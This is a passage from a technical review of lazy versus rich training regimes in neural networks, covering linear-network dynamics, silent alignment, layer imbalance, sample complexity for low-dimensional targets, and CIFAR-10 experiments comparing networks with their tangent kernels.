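where u₀ is its initial value. The time to learn a pair is roughly proportional to 1/m. For example, if two pairs have strengths 3 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the stronger one is half learned at t = 1.33 and the weaker one at t = 3.45. When the stronger is half learned, the weaker has reached only 1.4% of its target.

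With δ = 10 instead, both pairs would be half learned after about 0.07 units of time. A lazy linear network with whitened inputs has nearly the same kernel eigenvalue in every direction, so it learns strong and weak pairs at the same speed. The stage-wise order arises because the kernel grows fastest in the directions the network is already learning.

Real networks don't start out aligned with the task, so Saxe and colleagues tested the formula from small random weights. The task had 32 items, each with 1,000 features generated from a binary tree so that related items shared many features. The formula approximated the learning curves of seven pairs well, both in a linear network and in one with tanh neurons, although competition between pairs delayed learning somewhat. They warn that the agreement for the tanh network probably depends on the task.

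Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024), in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, explain what happens with ordinary random weights, which are not exactly balanced. In a wide network of width n whose weights start with standard deviation τ, a pair with current strength u learns at a rate proportional to

√(u² + τ⁴n²)

This is the one-weight formula with |δ| = 2τ²n. A pair trains lazily while its strength is well below τ²n and richly once its strength is well above that, so one network can be lazy in some directions and rich in others.

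The short lazy phase at the start helps pairs of weights reach the right sign. In an exactly balanced network, a pair that starts with the wrong sign, such as a = 0.1 and w = −0.1, shrinks to zero and stays there. In a random wide network, a pair's learning rate never falls to zero, so every pair can cross to the right sign and then learn faster.

Tu and colleagues applied this to recovering a low-rank d × d matrix hidden in noise. If τ²n is much larger than d, every direction stays lazy and the network fits signal and noise at the same speed. If τ²n is much smaller than d, the signal directions cross the threshold and converge first. In an experiment with a rank-five matrix, the five largest singular values sped up as they crossed the threshold. Test error was lowest in the short period after they converged and before the network fitted the noise, so this advantage depends on stopping early.

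### Silent alignment

A rich network can change its kernel almost completely before its loss falls noticeably. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) call this silent alignment in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*. They studied it in a two-layer linear network with one output, whitened inputs and small random initial weights.

While the output is close to zero, the errors are almost constant. The first layer therefore keeps growing along the target direction, and this growth soon outweighs its random initial values. If the weights grow tenfold, from about 0.001 to 0.01, the kernel is already much larger along the target direction, but the output is still only about 0.0001.

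For a target of strength m and initial weights of scale s, alignment takes about 1/m, regardless of s. The loss starts to fall at about (1/m) ln(m/s²), which is much later when s is small. By then the kernel has its final shape, with twice as much weight on the target direction as on any other, and only its overall size changes afterward.

The final function is therefore a kernel regression. If the kernel matrix during fitting is g(t)K∞, where K∞ is fixed and g(t) is a growing scalar, the residuals follow dr/dt = −g(t) K∞ r. The factor g(t) changes only the speed of learning, so the network reaches the same solution as it would with the fixed kernel K∞. Unlike the kernel of a lazy network, K∞ depends on the training data.

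In this linear network, the result is less informative than it sounds, because regression with the kernel from any point in training would give the same function. Atanasov and colleagues found stronger evidence in ReLU networks. They trained a two-layer network on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of zeros and ones. The kernel aligned with the labels by about t = 50, but the loss and the kernel's size began to change only at about t = 300. Regression with the final kernel closely matched the network's predictions on test images, while regression with the initial kernel did not. The predictions of a convolutional network trained on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images also correlated strongly with those of its final kernel.

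Whitening matters because correlated inputs first pull the first layer towards the wrong direction. The layer then has to change direction while the loss is falling, so the kernel changes shape during fitting. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a two-layer ReLU network matched its final kernel less closely as the images became less white, but the final kernel still predicted the network much better than the initial one did.

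Depth also narrows the gap between the two phases. In linear networks with L ≥ 3 layers, the times for alignment and fitting both grow like s^(−(L−2)), although alignment still came first in the experiments. The final kernel weights the target direction L times as heavily as the others.

### Exact solutions for unequal layers

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the training of two-layer linear networks with several outputs for any degree of imbalance of a particular form. They made three assumptions:

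- the inputs are whitened;
- the initial weights satisfy W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = δI, where I is the identity matrix, so every hidden direction has the same imbalance (they write λ for δ);
- the number of hidden neurons equals the number of inputs or outputs, whichever is smaller.

The third assumption excludes very wide networks, but Tu and colleagues' approximation applies to them. The initial weights do not have to be aligned with the task.

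Dominé and colleagues track the products W₁ᵀW₁, W₂W₁ and W₂W₂ᵀ rather than W₁ and W₂ separately. These products determine the network's function and its tangent kernel, and together they obey a matrix Riccati equation, a type of quadratic differential equation with a known solution. If the weights start aligned with the task, the learning curve of each singular value becomes S-shaped as δ approaches zero and approaches 1 − exp(−|δ|t) as |δ| becomes very large. In simulations with δ equal to −2, 0 and 2, the formulas matched the loss, the outputs, the weight correlations and the kernel throughout training.

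The solutions also show what each layer has learned by the end. For a pair of strength m, the squared singular values of the two layers are

√(m² + δ²/4) + δ/2 for W₂, and √(m² + δ²/4) − δ/2 for W₁

With m = 1 and δ = 10, these are 10.1 and 0.1. In a network with as many inputs as outputs, the large layer stays close to a scaled rotation and contains almost no information about the task. The small layer takes on the task's structure, but it contributes so little to the kernel that training still counts as lazy.

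This hidden structure can help a network extend a new feature to related items. Dominé and colleagues trained networks to predict the features of living things, then added a new feature and trained it on a single item, with the other weights frozen. Networks with balanced layers or a larger output layer extended the feature sensibly to related items, but those with a larger input layer did not. The results improved as δ increased, even though large δ makes the kernel almost constant.

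Among networks with equally many inputs and outputs, balanced ones are least affected by random noise in their trained weights, because they fit the data with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the example above, that sum is 2 for δ = 0 and 10.2 for δ = 10.

The shape of the network determines which imbalance between the layers makes training lazy. If the network has more inputs than outputs, making the output layer's weights much larger makes training lazy, while making the input layer's weights much larger leads to delayed rich learning. If it has more outputs than inputs, these effects are reversed. If it has equal numbers of inputs and outputs, either imbalance makes training lazy.

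### In ReLU networks, larger output weights speed up feature learning

Nonlinear networks can respond to imbalance in the opposite way. A ReLU neuron contributes a·max(0, w · x) to the output, and δ = a² − ‖w‖² is conserved for each neuron. The direction of w determines which inputs activate the neuron, so features change when w changes direction.

The gradient with respect to w is proportional to a, and a given change turns a short vector further than a long one, so w turns at a speed proportional to a/‖w‖. The size of the neuron's contribution, a‖w‖, changes at a rate proportional to a² + ‖w‖². The table compares three neurons that initially contribute the same function.

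| δ | a | ‖w‖ | Speed of turning, a/‖w‖ | Speed of change in size, a² + ‖w‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

Faster feature learning requires the output weights to be larger than the input weights. Each neuron then changes direction long before its contribution to the network's output has grown. If the input weights are larger, each neuron fits the data by changing its size while its direction stays almost fixed. Training is then lazy, provided there are enough neurons to fit the data this way.

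In a linear network, larger output weights also make w turn quickly, but this barely affects the kernel because the constant a² term dominates it. In a ReLU network, that term contributes only for pairs of inputs that both activate the neuron. As w turns, the set of such pairs changes, so the kernel changes even though a hardly does.

Kunin and colleagues tested this by repeating Chizat and colleagues' experiment with a three-neuron teacher. The student had 50 neurons, 20 training examples in two dimensions, and the weights in the first and last rows of the table. Its neurons lined up closely with the teacher's when δ = 1 but not at all when δ = −1. They then varied both the overall scale and δ in 100 dimensions, with 1,000 examples and 16 runs per setting. The lowest test loss came from a small overall scale combined with larger output weights. In those networks the neurons' on/off patterns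 changed a lot even though the weights moved little, so judging by weight movement alone would wrongly suggest lazy training.

Imbalance can also decide which neurons learn a feature. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) trained eight student neurons to match a single teacher neuron, starting them all with the same direction and the same contribution. When all eight had the same δ, they all turned to the teacher's direction and contributed equally. When one had δ = 32 and the other seven had δ = −32, the first learned the feature alone and the contributions of the others shrank to zero. It removed the error before the others could turn. Both networks learned the same function, so they could not be told apart by test error. Wang proved the result for normally distributed inputs, unlimited data, sufficiently large imbalances and a starting angle of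 at most 60°.

Layer balance doesn't explain every difference between lazy and rich networks. Kunin and colleagues note that the NTK and mean-field scalings give the neurons the same distribution of δ, even though the NTK scaling is lazy at infinite width and the mean-field scaling is rich.

Their theory of nonlinear networks covers only two layers, so they tested deeper networks experimentally. They divided the first layer's initial weights by a constant. In networks without normalisation layers, they also multiplied the last layer's initial weights by the same constant to keep the initial function unchanged.

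- **Digits:** In a small convolutional network trained on MNIST for 500 epochs, changing the constant could strengthen or weaken the early movement of the kernel. This movement followed changes in the on/off patterns more than the distance the weights moved.
- **Photographs:** In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, smaller initial filters in the first layer led to smoother learned filters that looked more like edge detectors. Accuracy was about the same for all the networks, so clearer features did not bring better generalisation here.
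- **Hierarchical data:** A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons learned an artificial task with eight classes, in which each class is built from features that are themselves built from simpler features. Making the first layer's weights smaller and the last layer's larger reduced the number of examples needed.
- **Modular arithmetic:** In a one-layer transformer, shrinking only the initial embedding weights, less than 6% of all parameters, considerably shortened the time to grokking, a sudden improvement on test data long after the network has fitted its training data.

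## Targets that depend on a few directions: how much data each regime needs

Rich training provably needs far fewer examples than lazy training when the target depends on only a few directions of a high-dimensional input. In sparse regression with a diagonal network, those directions are coordinate axes. Fully connected networks can gain the same kind of advantage when the directions are arbitrary.

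The simplest such target is a single-index function,

f*(x) = g(u · x)

where x has d entries, u is an unknown direction of length 1, and g is a function of one number. A multi-index function depends in the same way on r directions, with r much smaller than d. Theorists usually draw x from a standard normal distribution, which looks the same from every direction, so the inputs alone reveal nothing about u. Simon and colleagues count these targets among the settings in which theorists can analyse networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights.

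### What a fixed kernel costs

A kernel K is rotation-invariant if K(x, x') stays the same when both inputs rotate together, which means it treats all directions alike. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) point out in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* that the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide fully connected network has this property at any depth, provided the initial weights are independent and Gaussian.

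Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. Rotating a polynomial of degree k gives another polynomial of degree k, and the kernel must learn both at the same speed. So it cannot learn the few polynomials that involve u faster than the rest, and must spread its capacity over all of the roughly d^k/k! independent polynomials of that degree.

As in sparse regression, the lazy solution can combine only P functions, one per training example. If there are D independent polynomials of degree k, these functions can capture on average at most a fraction P/D of the squared size of any one of them. For d = 100:

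| Degree k | Independent polynomials of degree k | d^k | Most that 1,000 examples can capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | 5,049 | 10,000 | 20% |
| 3 | 171,600 | 1,000,000 | 0.6% |

By contrast, 103 numbers are enough to specify a single-index cubic in 100 dimensions: 99 for the direction and four for the coefficients of g.

Ghorbani and colleagues proved a sharp version of this count for large d. If P is well above d^k and well below d^(k+1), kernel regression with a suitable penalty learns the best polynomial approximation of degree k and nothing beyond it. No other method based on a rotation-invariant kernel does better. The result holds for each individual target, not only for the worst case.

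Limited width has a similar effect even with unlimited data. If the width n lies between d^k and d^(k+1), a network that trains only its last layer can fit polynomials up to degree k, and one linearised in its first-layer weights can fit up to degree k + 1. In simulations with d = 30 and d = 50, linearised networks did no better than a constant prediction on the cubic Σᵢ (xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ). Ghorbani and colleagues then pointed each neuron's incoming weights along a single coordinate axis, which suits this target, and trained only the last layer. The error fell well below that of a constant prediction, so the earlier failure was due to the choice of features, not the two-layer architecture.

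### Quadratic targets and three ways to train

For quadratic targets, exact formulas show how much a network gains by choosing its own directions. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, studied

f*(x) = xᵀBx + b

where x is standard normal, B is a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d ≥ 0, and the constant b makes the average of f* zero. Their networks have two layers and squared activations, and the initial weights have no preferred direction. The amount of data is unlimited, and n and d grow together with a fixed ratio ρ = n/d.

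One more quantity enters the formulas:

τ = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / (d Σᵢ λᵢ²)

It is 1 if the target depends equally on all directions and 1/d if the target depends on only one. The errors below are fractions of the error from always predicting zero.

- **Random features**, where only the last layer trains: 1 − τρ/(1 + ρ).
- **The linearised network**, with trainable first-layer weights: (1 − ρ)²(1 − τ) + (1 − ρ)τ on average if ρ < 1, and zero otherwise.
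- **The fully trained network**: the share of Σᵢ λᵢ² that comes from outside the n largest eigenvalues.

The last formula describes where stochastic gradient descent ends up with very small steps, a fresh example at each step, and last-layer weights fixed at 1. For half as many neurons as dimensions (ρ = ½), the formulas give:

| Target | τ | Random features | Linearised | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
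| One direction only | near 0 | about 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Eigenvalues drawn from an exponential distribution | ½ | 83% | 38% | 3% |
| All directions equally | 1 | 67% | 50% | 50% |

The linearised network can fit all of the target except the part that lies entirely in directions perpendicular to the network's initial weight vectors. With n = d/2 random vectors, half of u's squared length lies in those perpendicular directions. The target is the square of u · x, so the network misses a quarter of it. Full training turns the weight vectors towards the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and a single neuron is enough for a one-direction target. Full training loses this advantage if every direction matters equally, because no direction is then a better choice than another.

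Ghorbani and colleagues tested the formulas at d = 450 with exponentially distributed eigenvalues, and the results agreed closely. However, the gap describes the effect of width, not how many examples each method needs. Once n ≥ d, the linearised network also reaches zero error on a quadratic target. Ghorbani and colleagues expected the gap to persist in wider networks for polynomials of higher degree, which a linearised network with n proportional to d cannot learn fully.

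### One large gradient step

A single gradient step can already put u into the first-layer weights. Take a two-layer network Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ · x) whose initial output is zero and whose weight vectors wⱼ start with length about 1. On the squared loss, the first step moves wⱼ in proportion to aⱼ times the average of f*(x) φ'(wⱼ · x) x. For a single-index target, the part of this average that points along u has size

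b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ (u · wⱼ) + ½ b₃g₃ (u · wⱼ)² + …

Here g_k is the average of g(z) h_k(z) over a standard normal z, and b_k is the same average with φ in place of g. The functions h_k are the Hermite polynomials: h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = z² − 1, h₃(z) = z³ − 3z and so on. They are a natural basis for Gaussian inputs because the average product of any two different ones is zero.

A random wⱼ is nearly perpendicular to u, with u · wⱼ of about 1/√d. In 100 dimensions that is 0.1, so the terms of the series shrink roughly like 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The network has to detect them through sampling noise. Each example contributes a vector of length about √d to the gradient, and averaging over P examples leaves random noise of length about √(d/P). The signal exceeds the noise when P is larger than:

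| First nonzero term | Size of the signal | Examples needed for one step | For d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 1 | d | 100 |
| g₂ | d^(−½) | d² | 10,000 |
| g₃ | d^(−1) | d³ | 1,000,000 |

The number of examples needed to find the direction u depends on the lowest degree that appears in the target. Once the weights point along u, the last layer only has to fit a function of one variable. The number of examples a kernel needs depends instead on the highest degree it has to fit.

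In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) analysed targets with a linear term, letting P, d and n grow in proportion. They proved that the first gradient of the first-layer weight matrix has approximately rank one, so all the neurons move along nearly the same line. If the step is large enough, the weight matrix acquires one outlying singular value, whose singular vector aligns with u. They measured the benefit by fitting the last layer with penalised regression on fresh examples.

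How much the step helps depends on its size. With a step size that doesn't grow with n, the test error falls but provably stays above that of the best linear function of the inputs, because each neuron moves only slightly. A step about √n times as large, which corresponds to μP, changes each neuron's weights by about their initial size. If both φ and g are the error function, an S-shaped curve similar to tanh, the test error is then at most of order d/P. With this much data, rotation-invariant kernels do no better than the best linear fit. Ba and colleagues proved such an advantage only for certain pairs of φ and g, and expect that other pairs generally need more than one step.

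Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, used the quadratic term instead. Their target is a polynomial of degree k in r directions, and each of these directions must leave a trace in the target's average second derivatives. Their training procedure has four stages:

1. Subtract the best constant and linear fit from the labels.
2. Take one large gradient step on the first layer of a ReLU network, with a weight decay that exactly cancels the initial weights.
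3. Draw new random biases.
4. Train only the last layer.

After stage 2, the weight vectors consist of the gradient alone, so they lie almost entirely in the space of the r useful directions. The last layer then works with random features in r dimensions instead of d. The whole procedure needs about

P ≈ d²r + d r^k

examples, compared with d^k for a kernel. With d = 100, r = 1 and k = 4, that is about 10,000 instead of 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Using fresh data for the last stage removes the factor d from the second term.

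Damian and colleagues tested this in ten dimensions with noisy labels and a target made of equal parts h₂ and h₄ in one direction, u. Random features and the linearised network learned only the quadratic half. The trained network's error fell from that of a constant prediction to almost zero without levelling off halfway, because the network can find u from the quadratic half and then easily fit the rest.

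The learned weights also transfer to new targets that depend on the same r directions. Retraining the last layer for such a target takes only about r^k examples, regardless of d. In an experiment, Damian and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of h₂ and h₃, then switched to h₃ alone. If the first stage had at least d² examples, a few new ones were enough to make progress. Otherwise, the network needed about d³, as a kernel without any earlier training would.

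These proofs cover training the two layers in separate stages. Damian and colleagues left open the usual case, in which both layers train together, because the layers' weights then depend on each other in ways that are hard to control.

### Targets without low-degree terms

The information exponent of the target is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which g_k is nonzero. It can be lower than the degree: z³ equals h₃ + 3h₁, so its information exponent is 1, while that of h₃ alone is 3. If the exponent is high, the initial gradient contains almost no information about u, and the target is hard for rich networks to learn too.

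Damian and colleagues proved a lower bound for the family of targets h_k(u · x), one for each direction u. The targets for directions u and v have a correlation of (u · v)^k. In d dimensions, there are very many directions whose inner products with each other are only about 1/√d, so the correlations between their targets are about d^(−k/2). Gradient descent on the squared loss learns about the labels through averages of the form "label times some function of the input", and these averages hardly differ from one target to the next. If P examples give an error of about 1/√P in each average, any network of reasonable size and training time needs at least about d^(k/2) examples. This last step is heuristic because the proof allows worst-case errors, while sampling errors are random.

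For k = 4 and d = 100, the lower bound is 10,000 samples, while the kernel requires 100 million. Feature learning could still need less data than the kernel, but the amount required now grows with the degree in both regimes.

For inputs with entries of +1 and −1, the standard example is a parity, which is the product of k particular entries, such as x₁x₂x₃. If the inputs are uniformly random, any two of these three entries give no information about the label, so lower-degree terms can't reveal which entries matter. A skewed input distribution can make the relevant entries detectable, and Damian and colleagues cite earlier work in which gradient descent learned parities for this reason.

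When a target depends on several directions, the amount of data needed depends on how many new ones the network must discover at once. The target's *leap* is the largest number it must discover in a single step when the terms are learned in the most favourable order. The parity x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, whereas x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because a network that has found x₁ can find x₂ through the second term and then x₃ through the third. Staircase targets like this one can be learnable with a number of examples proportional to d. A leap of 2 doesn't always require more, since two-layer networks can learn a noisy version of x₁x₂ with that many examples.

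All these estimates assume that each example affects the first-layer weights only through an average in which its label y appears to the first power. This assumption fails when training reuses examples. After one step, wⱼ contains a small multiple of yᵢxᵢ for every training example i. When training reuses example i, wⱼ · xᵢ depends on yᵢ, and so does the slope φ'(wⱼ · xᵢ). The gradient multiplies this slope by yᵢ, which produces terms in yᵢ².

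Squaring the labels can reduce the number of examples needed to find u. If y = h₃(z), the average of y · h₂(z) is zero, but the average of y² · h₂(z) is 36, so the information exponent of y² is 2. By the noise estimate above, finding u would then take about d² examples instead of d³. The lower bound for h_k doesn't rule this out because it covers only averages that are linear in the label. Squaring doesn't help with a parity, because y² is always 1.

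### When the inputs already favour the useful directions

Kernels lose much less if the inputs vary mostly in the directions that matter. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, let the target depend on d₀ of the d directions and made the inputs c times as large in those directions as in the others. For a rotation-invariant kernel, the effective dimension

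d_eff = max(d₀, d/c²)

then takes the place of d. With d = 100 and d₀ = 10, the number of examples needed for a cubic is about:

| c² | d_eff | d_eff³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 25 | 15,625 |
| 10 or more | 10 | 1,000 |

The kernel still treats all directions equally, but it compares inputs through their inner product, which the useful directions now dominate.

Photographs plausibly have this structure. Most of an image's variation is in its low spatial frequencies, the broad patches of light and dark, and its label mostly depends on them too. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this idea on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small training images of clothing in ten classes. They compared a two-layer network of 4,096 neurons with its linearisation, with random features that had the same number of parameters, and with the corresponding infinite-width kernels. On the original images,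 all reached similar accuracy. When they added high-frequency noise to the training and test images, the lazy methods lost accuracy quickly, while the trained network lost much less.

The noise leaves the useful frequencies unchanged and makes the images vary more evenly in all directions, so the result fits the theory well. But real images have a more complicated structure than a fixed set of useful directions, and the formula for d_eff is at best a rough guide to them.

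### Judging whether two symbols are the same

The number of examples a network needs can also depend strongly on the regime when the target is a relation between two parts of the input. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, trained two-layer ReLU networks to judge whether two symbols are equal. Each symbol is a random vector with d entries, and the network receives two of them side by side. Training pairs come from a fixed set of S symbols and test pairs use new ones, so memorising the training symbols doesn't help. They varied the output divisor γ from 1 (μP) down to 0.00001 (very lazy).

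Four neurons are enough to do the task well. If z and z' are the two symbols and 1 is a vector of ones, they can compute

|1 · (z + z')| − c |1 · (z − z')|

and answer "same" if the result is positive. For equal symbols, the second term is zero and the answer is always right. For different symbols, the answer is right with probability (2/π) arctan(c), which is 50% for c = 1 and 94% for c = 10. The neurons behind the first term weight the two symbols identically, and those behind the second weight them oppositely.

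Rich networks learned weights with this structure, and the opposing neurons had the larger output weights. From a simplified model of the training process, Tong and Pehlevan estimated the test accuracy for three or more symbols as

½ + ½ Φ(√(2(S² − S) / (13(π − 2))))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives 91% for three symbols and 97% for five. The dimension d does not appear in the formula, and in simulations it made no difference to the rich networks' accuracy.

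For an infinitely wide lazy network, the test error is provably at most of order exp(−S/d²). A number of symbols S proportional to d² is therefore enough, but the bound doesn't show that the network needs that many. In the simulations, lazier networks needed more symbols and their accuracy depended strongly on d, which supports a real gap between the lazy and rich regimes.

The pattern held in two image tasks, one with random bit patterns and one with rotatable shapes made of five squares. In a harder task, networks had to decide whether two photographs from CIFAR-100 belonged to the same class, and were tested on classes absent from training. Richer networks again tended to do better, but the richest network did worst, perhaps because it overfitted the limited number of images.

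### Many features of unequal strength

A target with only a few directions is a crude model of a task such as recognising objects, which probably depends on many features of unequal importance. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) let the number of features m grow in proportion to d. Their target is a two-layer network,

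f*(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ φ(uᵢ · x)

with strengths v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … ≥ v_m ≥ 0 and noisy labels. They asked how well the best possible learner could do with P examples, regardless of computing time. This learner knows how the data arise but not the directions uᵢ.

Finding each uᵢ amounts to a separate single-index problem in which the errors on all the other features act as extra noise. Feature i becomes learnable when

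(P/d) vᵢ² / (Δ + ε) > λ

where Δ is the variance of the label noise, ε is the learner's current test error, and λ is a constant that depends on φ. Below the threshold, the learner's estimate of uᵢ is no better than chance. At the threshold, the overlap between the estimate and uᵢ jumps to a definite positive value. As P grows, the features cross the threshold in order of strength, and the test error falls in a series of small steps.

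If the strengths follow a power law, vᵢ ∝ i^(−β) with β > ½, the number of learnable features grows as about (P/d)^(1/(2β)) until it reaches m at about P = m^(2β) d. Each learned feature contributes an error of about d/P, so the total error falls as P^(1/(2β) − 1) at first and as 1/P once all m are learned. With β = 1, the tenth-strongest feature needs roughly 100 times as many examples as the strongest, and the error initially falls only as 1/√P.

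The jumps depend on the activation function. They occur for odd functions such as tanh, which have no h₂ term. The linear term doesn't affect the outcome here, so the relevant information exponent is at least 3. For a single feature, ReLU has no threshold, and |z| has a gradual one.

Nguyen and Barbier's derivation relies on methods from statistical physics that have no rigorous proof in this setting. Simulations with d = 200 and m = 100 matched the predicted errors and overlaps, but they started from the correct directions for the features predicted to be learnable, so they did not test the predicted number of learnable features. Networks trained with Adam followed nearly the same power laws when their width was close to that number. Wider networks did worse because they fitted noise in place of the features they could not yet learn. With large amounts of data, about the weakest 5% of the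 features remained unlearned. This may reflect a limit on what efficient algorithms can find, or it may be due to the choice of training settings.

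## Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10: trained networks against their own kernels

If trained image classifiers were lazy, each one would be about as accurate as its own linearised model. Between 2019 and 2023, several groups tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Convolutional networks were usually more accurate than their own kernels, by a few percentage points to more than 30. The researchers often left out standard training techniques to keep the network and the kernel as similar as possible, so the accuracies are useful for comparing the two but don't show what image classifiers can do today.

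A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, applying the same weights at every position. Each filter produces a channel, a map of how strongly each part of the image matches the filter. The number of channels per layer is the network's width.

### Making VGG-11 and ResNet lazy

Chizat and colleagues trained VGG-11, a widely used network with 11 layers of weights, for 70 epochs at each of several values of the output multiplier α, from 1 (normal training) to 10⁷. Test accuracy dropped significantly as α grew and then levelled off, which suggests that the network had reached the lazy regime.

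A wider network has more initial features to combine, so it might lose less from lazy training. A test of this idea used a VGG-11 with eight times as many channels and a ResNet-18, whose shortcut connections let signals skip layers, with seven times as many. Each network was trained both normally and with α = 10⁷. With α = 10⁷, the neurons' on/off patterns stayed the same throughout training.

| Widened network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
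|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, normal training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-18, normal training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The linearised networks also did much worse than older methods with fixed features. A method that uses random patches of the training images as filters scored 84.2%, and one with filters designed in advance scored 82.3%. So fixed features alone can't explain why the linearised networks scored only 57% and 62%.

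### Why the linearised networks failed to fit their training data

The training accuracies in the table are more surprising. Both linearised networks misclassified about 40% of the training images, even though they had far more weights than training examples. Chizat and colleagues traced this to poor conditioning, meaning the tangent kernel's eigenvalues differ enormously in size. Gradient descent fits the patterns with small eigenvalues slowly, so training stops long before it has fitted them.

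They computed the eigenvalues of VGG-11's kernel on 500 images. With ten outputs per image, the kernel has 5,000 eigenvalues, one for each pattern of error. The top 0.2%, about ten, were roughly ten times as large as the next ones, and the rest fell approximately as 1/i, where i is the eigenvalue's rank.

For example, suppose that the largest eigenvalue is 1, the 11th is 0.1, and from there the eigenvalues fall in proportion to 1/i, where i is their rank. At a learning rate of 1, plain gradient descent removes the error along the top pattern in one step but needs about 600 steps to halve the error along the 1,000th. Raising the learning rate hardly helps, because training becomes unstable at rates above 2.

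Random-pixel images gave a similar set of eigenvalues, so the problem seems to lie in the linearised architecture rather than in the photographs. George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022) also found lazy training slow in *Lazy vs hasty*. They trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs at α = 1, but needed 1,000 epochs for it to converge at α = 100.

Chizat and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that lazy training of these standard networks works badly in practice, but it does not establish how well the same kernels would do if they fitted the training data completely.

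### The exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network

Kernel regression can avoid slow convergence by solving for the final predictor directly. Arora, Du and colleagues did this in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019), using the exact tangent kernels of infinitely wide convolutional networks. They computed each kernel layer by layer, much as for a fully connected network, but they also had to track the similarity between every position in one image and every position in another. For CIFAR-10, that means about a million pairs of positions for each pair of images.

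Each kernel was compared with a finite network of the same architecture and 1,024 channels. Neither used data augmentation (extra training images made by altering the originals), and the networks had no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training. Some models used global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions just before the last layer.

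| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, global pooling | Kernel, global pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The best kernel reached 77.4%, about ten points above the previous best result for a fixed kernel and almost 16 points above Chizat and colleagues' better linearised network, even though the kernel was trained without augmentation. Part of the difference from the linearised network probably comes from using the exact infinite-width kernel. When Arora and colleagues approximated their kernels with the gradients of random 128-channel networks, accuracy fell by up to five points even on the easier task of telling aeroplanes from cars.

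The kernels beat several of the shallower networks, but depth helped the networks much more than it helped the kernels. Without pooling, going from 3 to 21 layers raised the network's accuracy by almost 16 points and barely changed the kernel's. One plausible reason is that extra layers are mainly useful when training can change what they compute. With pooling and at least four layers, the networks were five to seven points more accurate than the kernels. Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits and that theories of the lazy regime probably can't fully explain the success of neural networks.

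### What pooling and preprocessing add

Global pooling improved Arora and colleagues' deeper kernels by 10 to 13 points. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, explained why. They proved that if images wrap around at the edges, a kernel with global pooling makes exactly the same predictions as one without pooling that has trained on every shifted copy of every image. The pooled kernel is the unpooled one averaged over all shifts, up to a constant factor:

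K_pooled(x, x') ∝ average over shifts g of K(g(x), x')

Training on the shifted copies would require 1,024 versions of each image, or about 51 million images in total. Averaging the kernel has the same effect without enlarging the kernel matrix.

Some of those shifts make unrealistic images, such as a horse whose head and neck are on opposite sides of the picture. Li and colleagues therefore limited the shifts to c pixels in each direction, a method they called local average pooling. On CIFAR-10, a kernel with five convolutional layers scored 66.6% without pooling, 76.8% with global pooling and 80.1% with c = 12. Adding mirror images of the training set raised the best tangent kernel's accuracy to 81.4%. On Fashion-MNIST, where the clothes are already centred, the best c was only 4.

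They gained even more accuracy by changing the input. They cut 2,048 random 5 × 5 patches out of the training images, normalised them, and used them as fixed filters in front of the kernel, which raised the tangent kernel's accuracy to 88.4%. These filters depend on the training images but not on the labels, so they adapt to photographs in general and not to the ten classes.

Their highest score, 88.9%, came from a different kernel, which describes an infinitely wide network with only its last layer trained. Without patches, this kernel again slightly beat the tangent kernel, 82.2% to 81.4%. Training the lower layers lazily brought no benefit in these experiments.

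*Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (2020) replaced the tangent kernel with "compositional" kernels, built by turning each operation of a network into an operation on the kernel matrix. The operations were small convolutions, average pooling and ReLUs. The best of these kernels reached 89.8% accuracy with mirror images added to the training data, compared with 93.4% for the corresponding ten-layer network.

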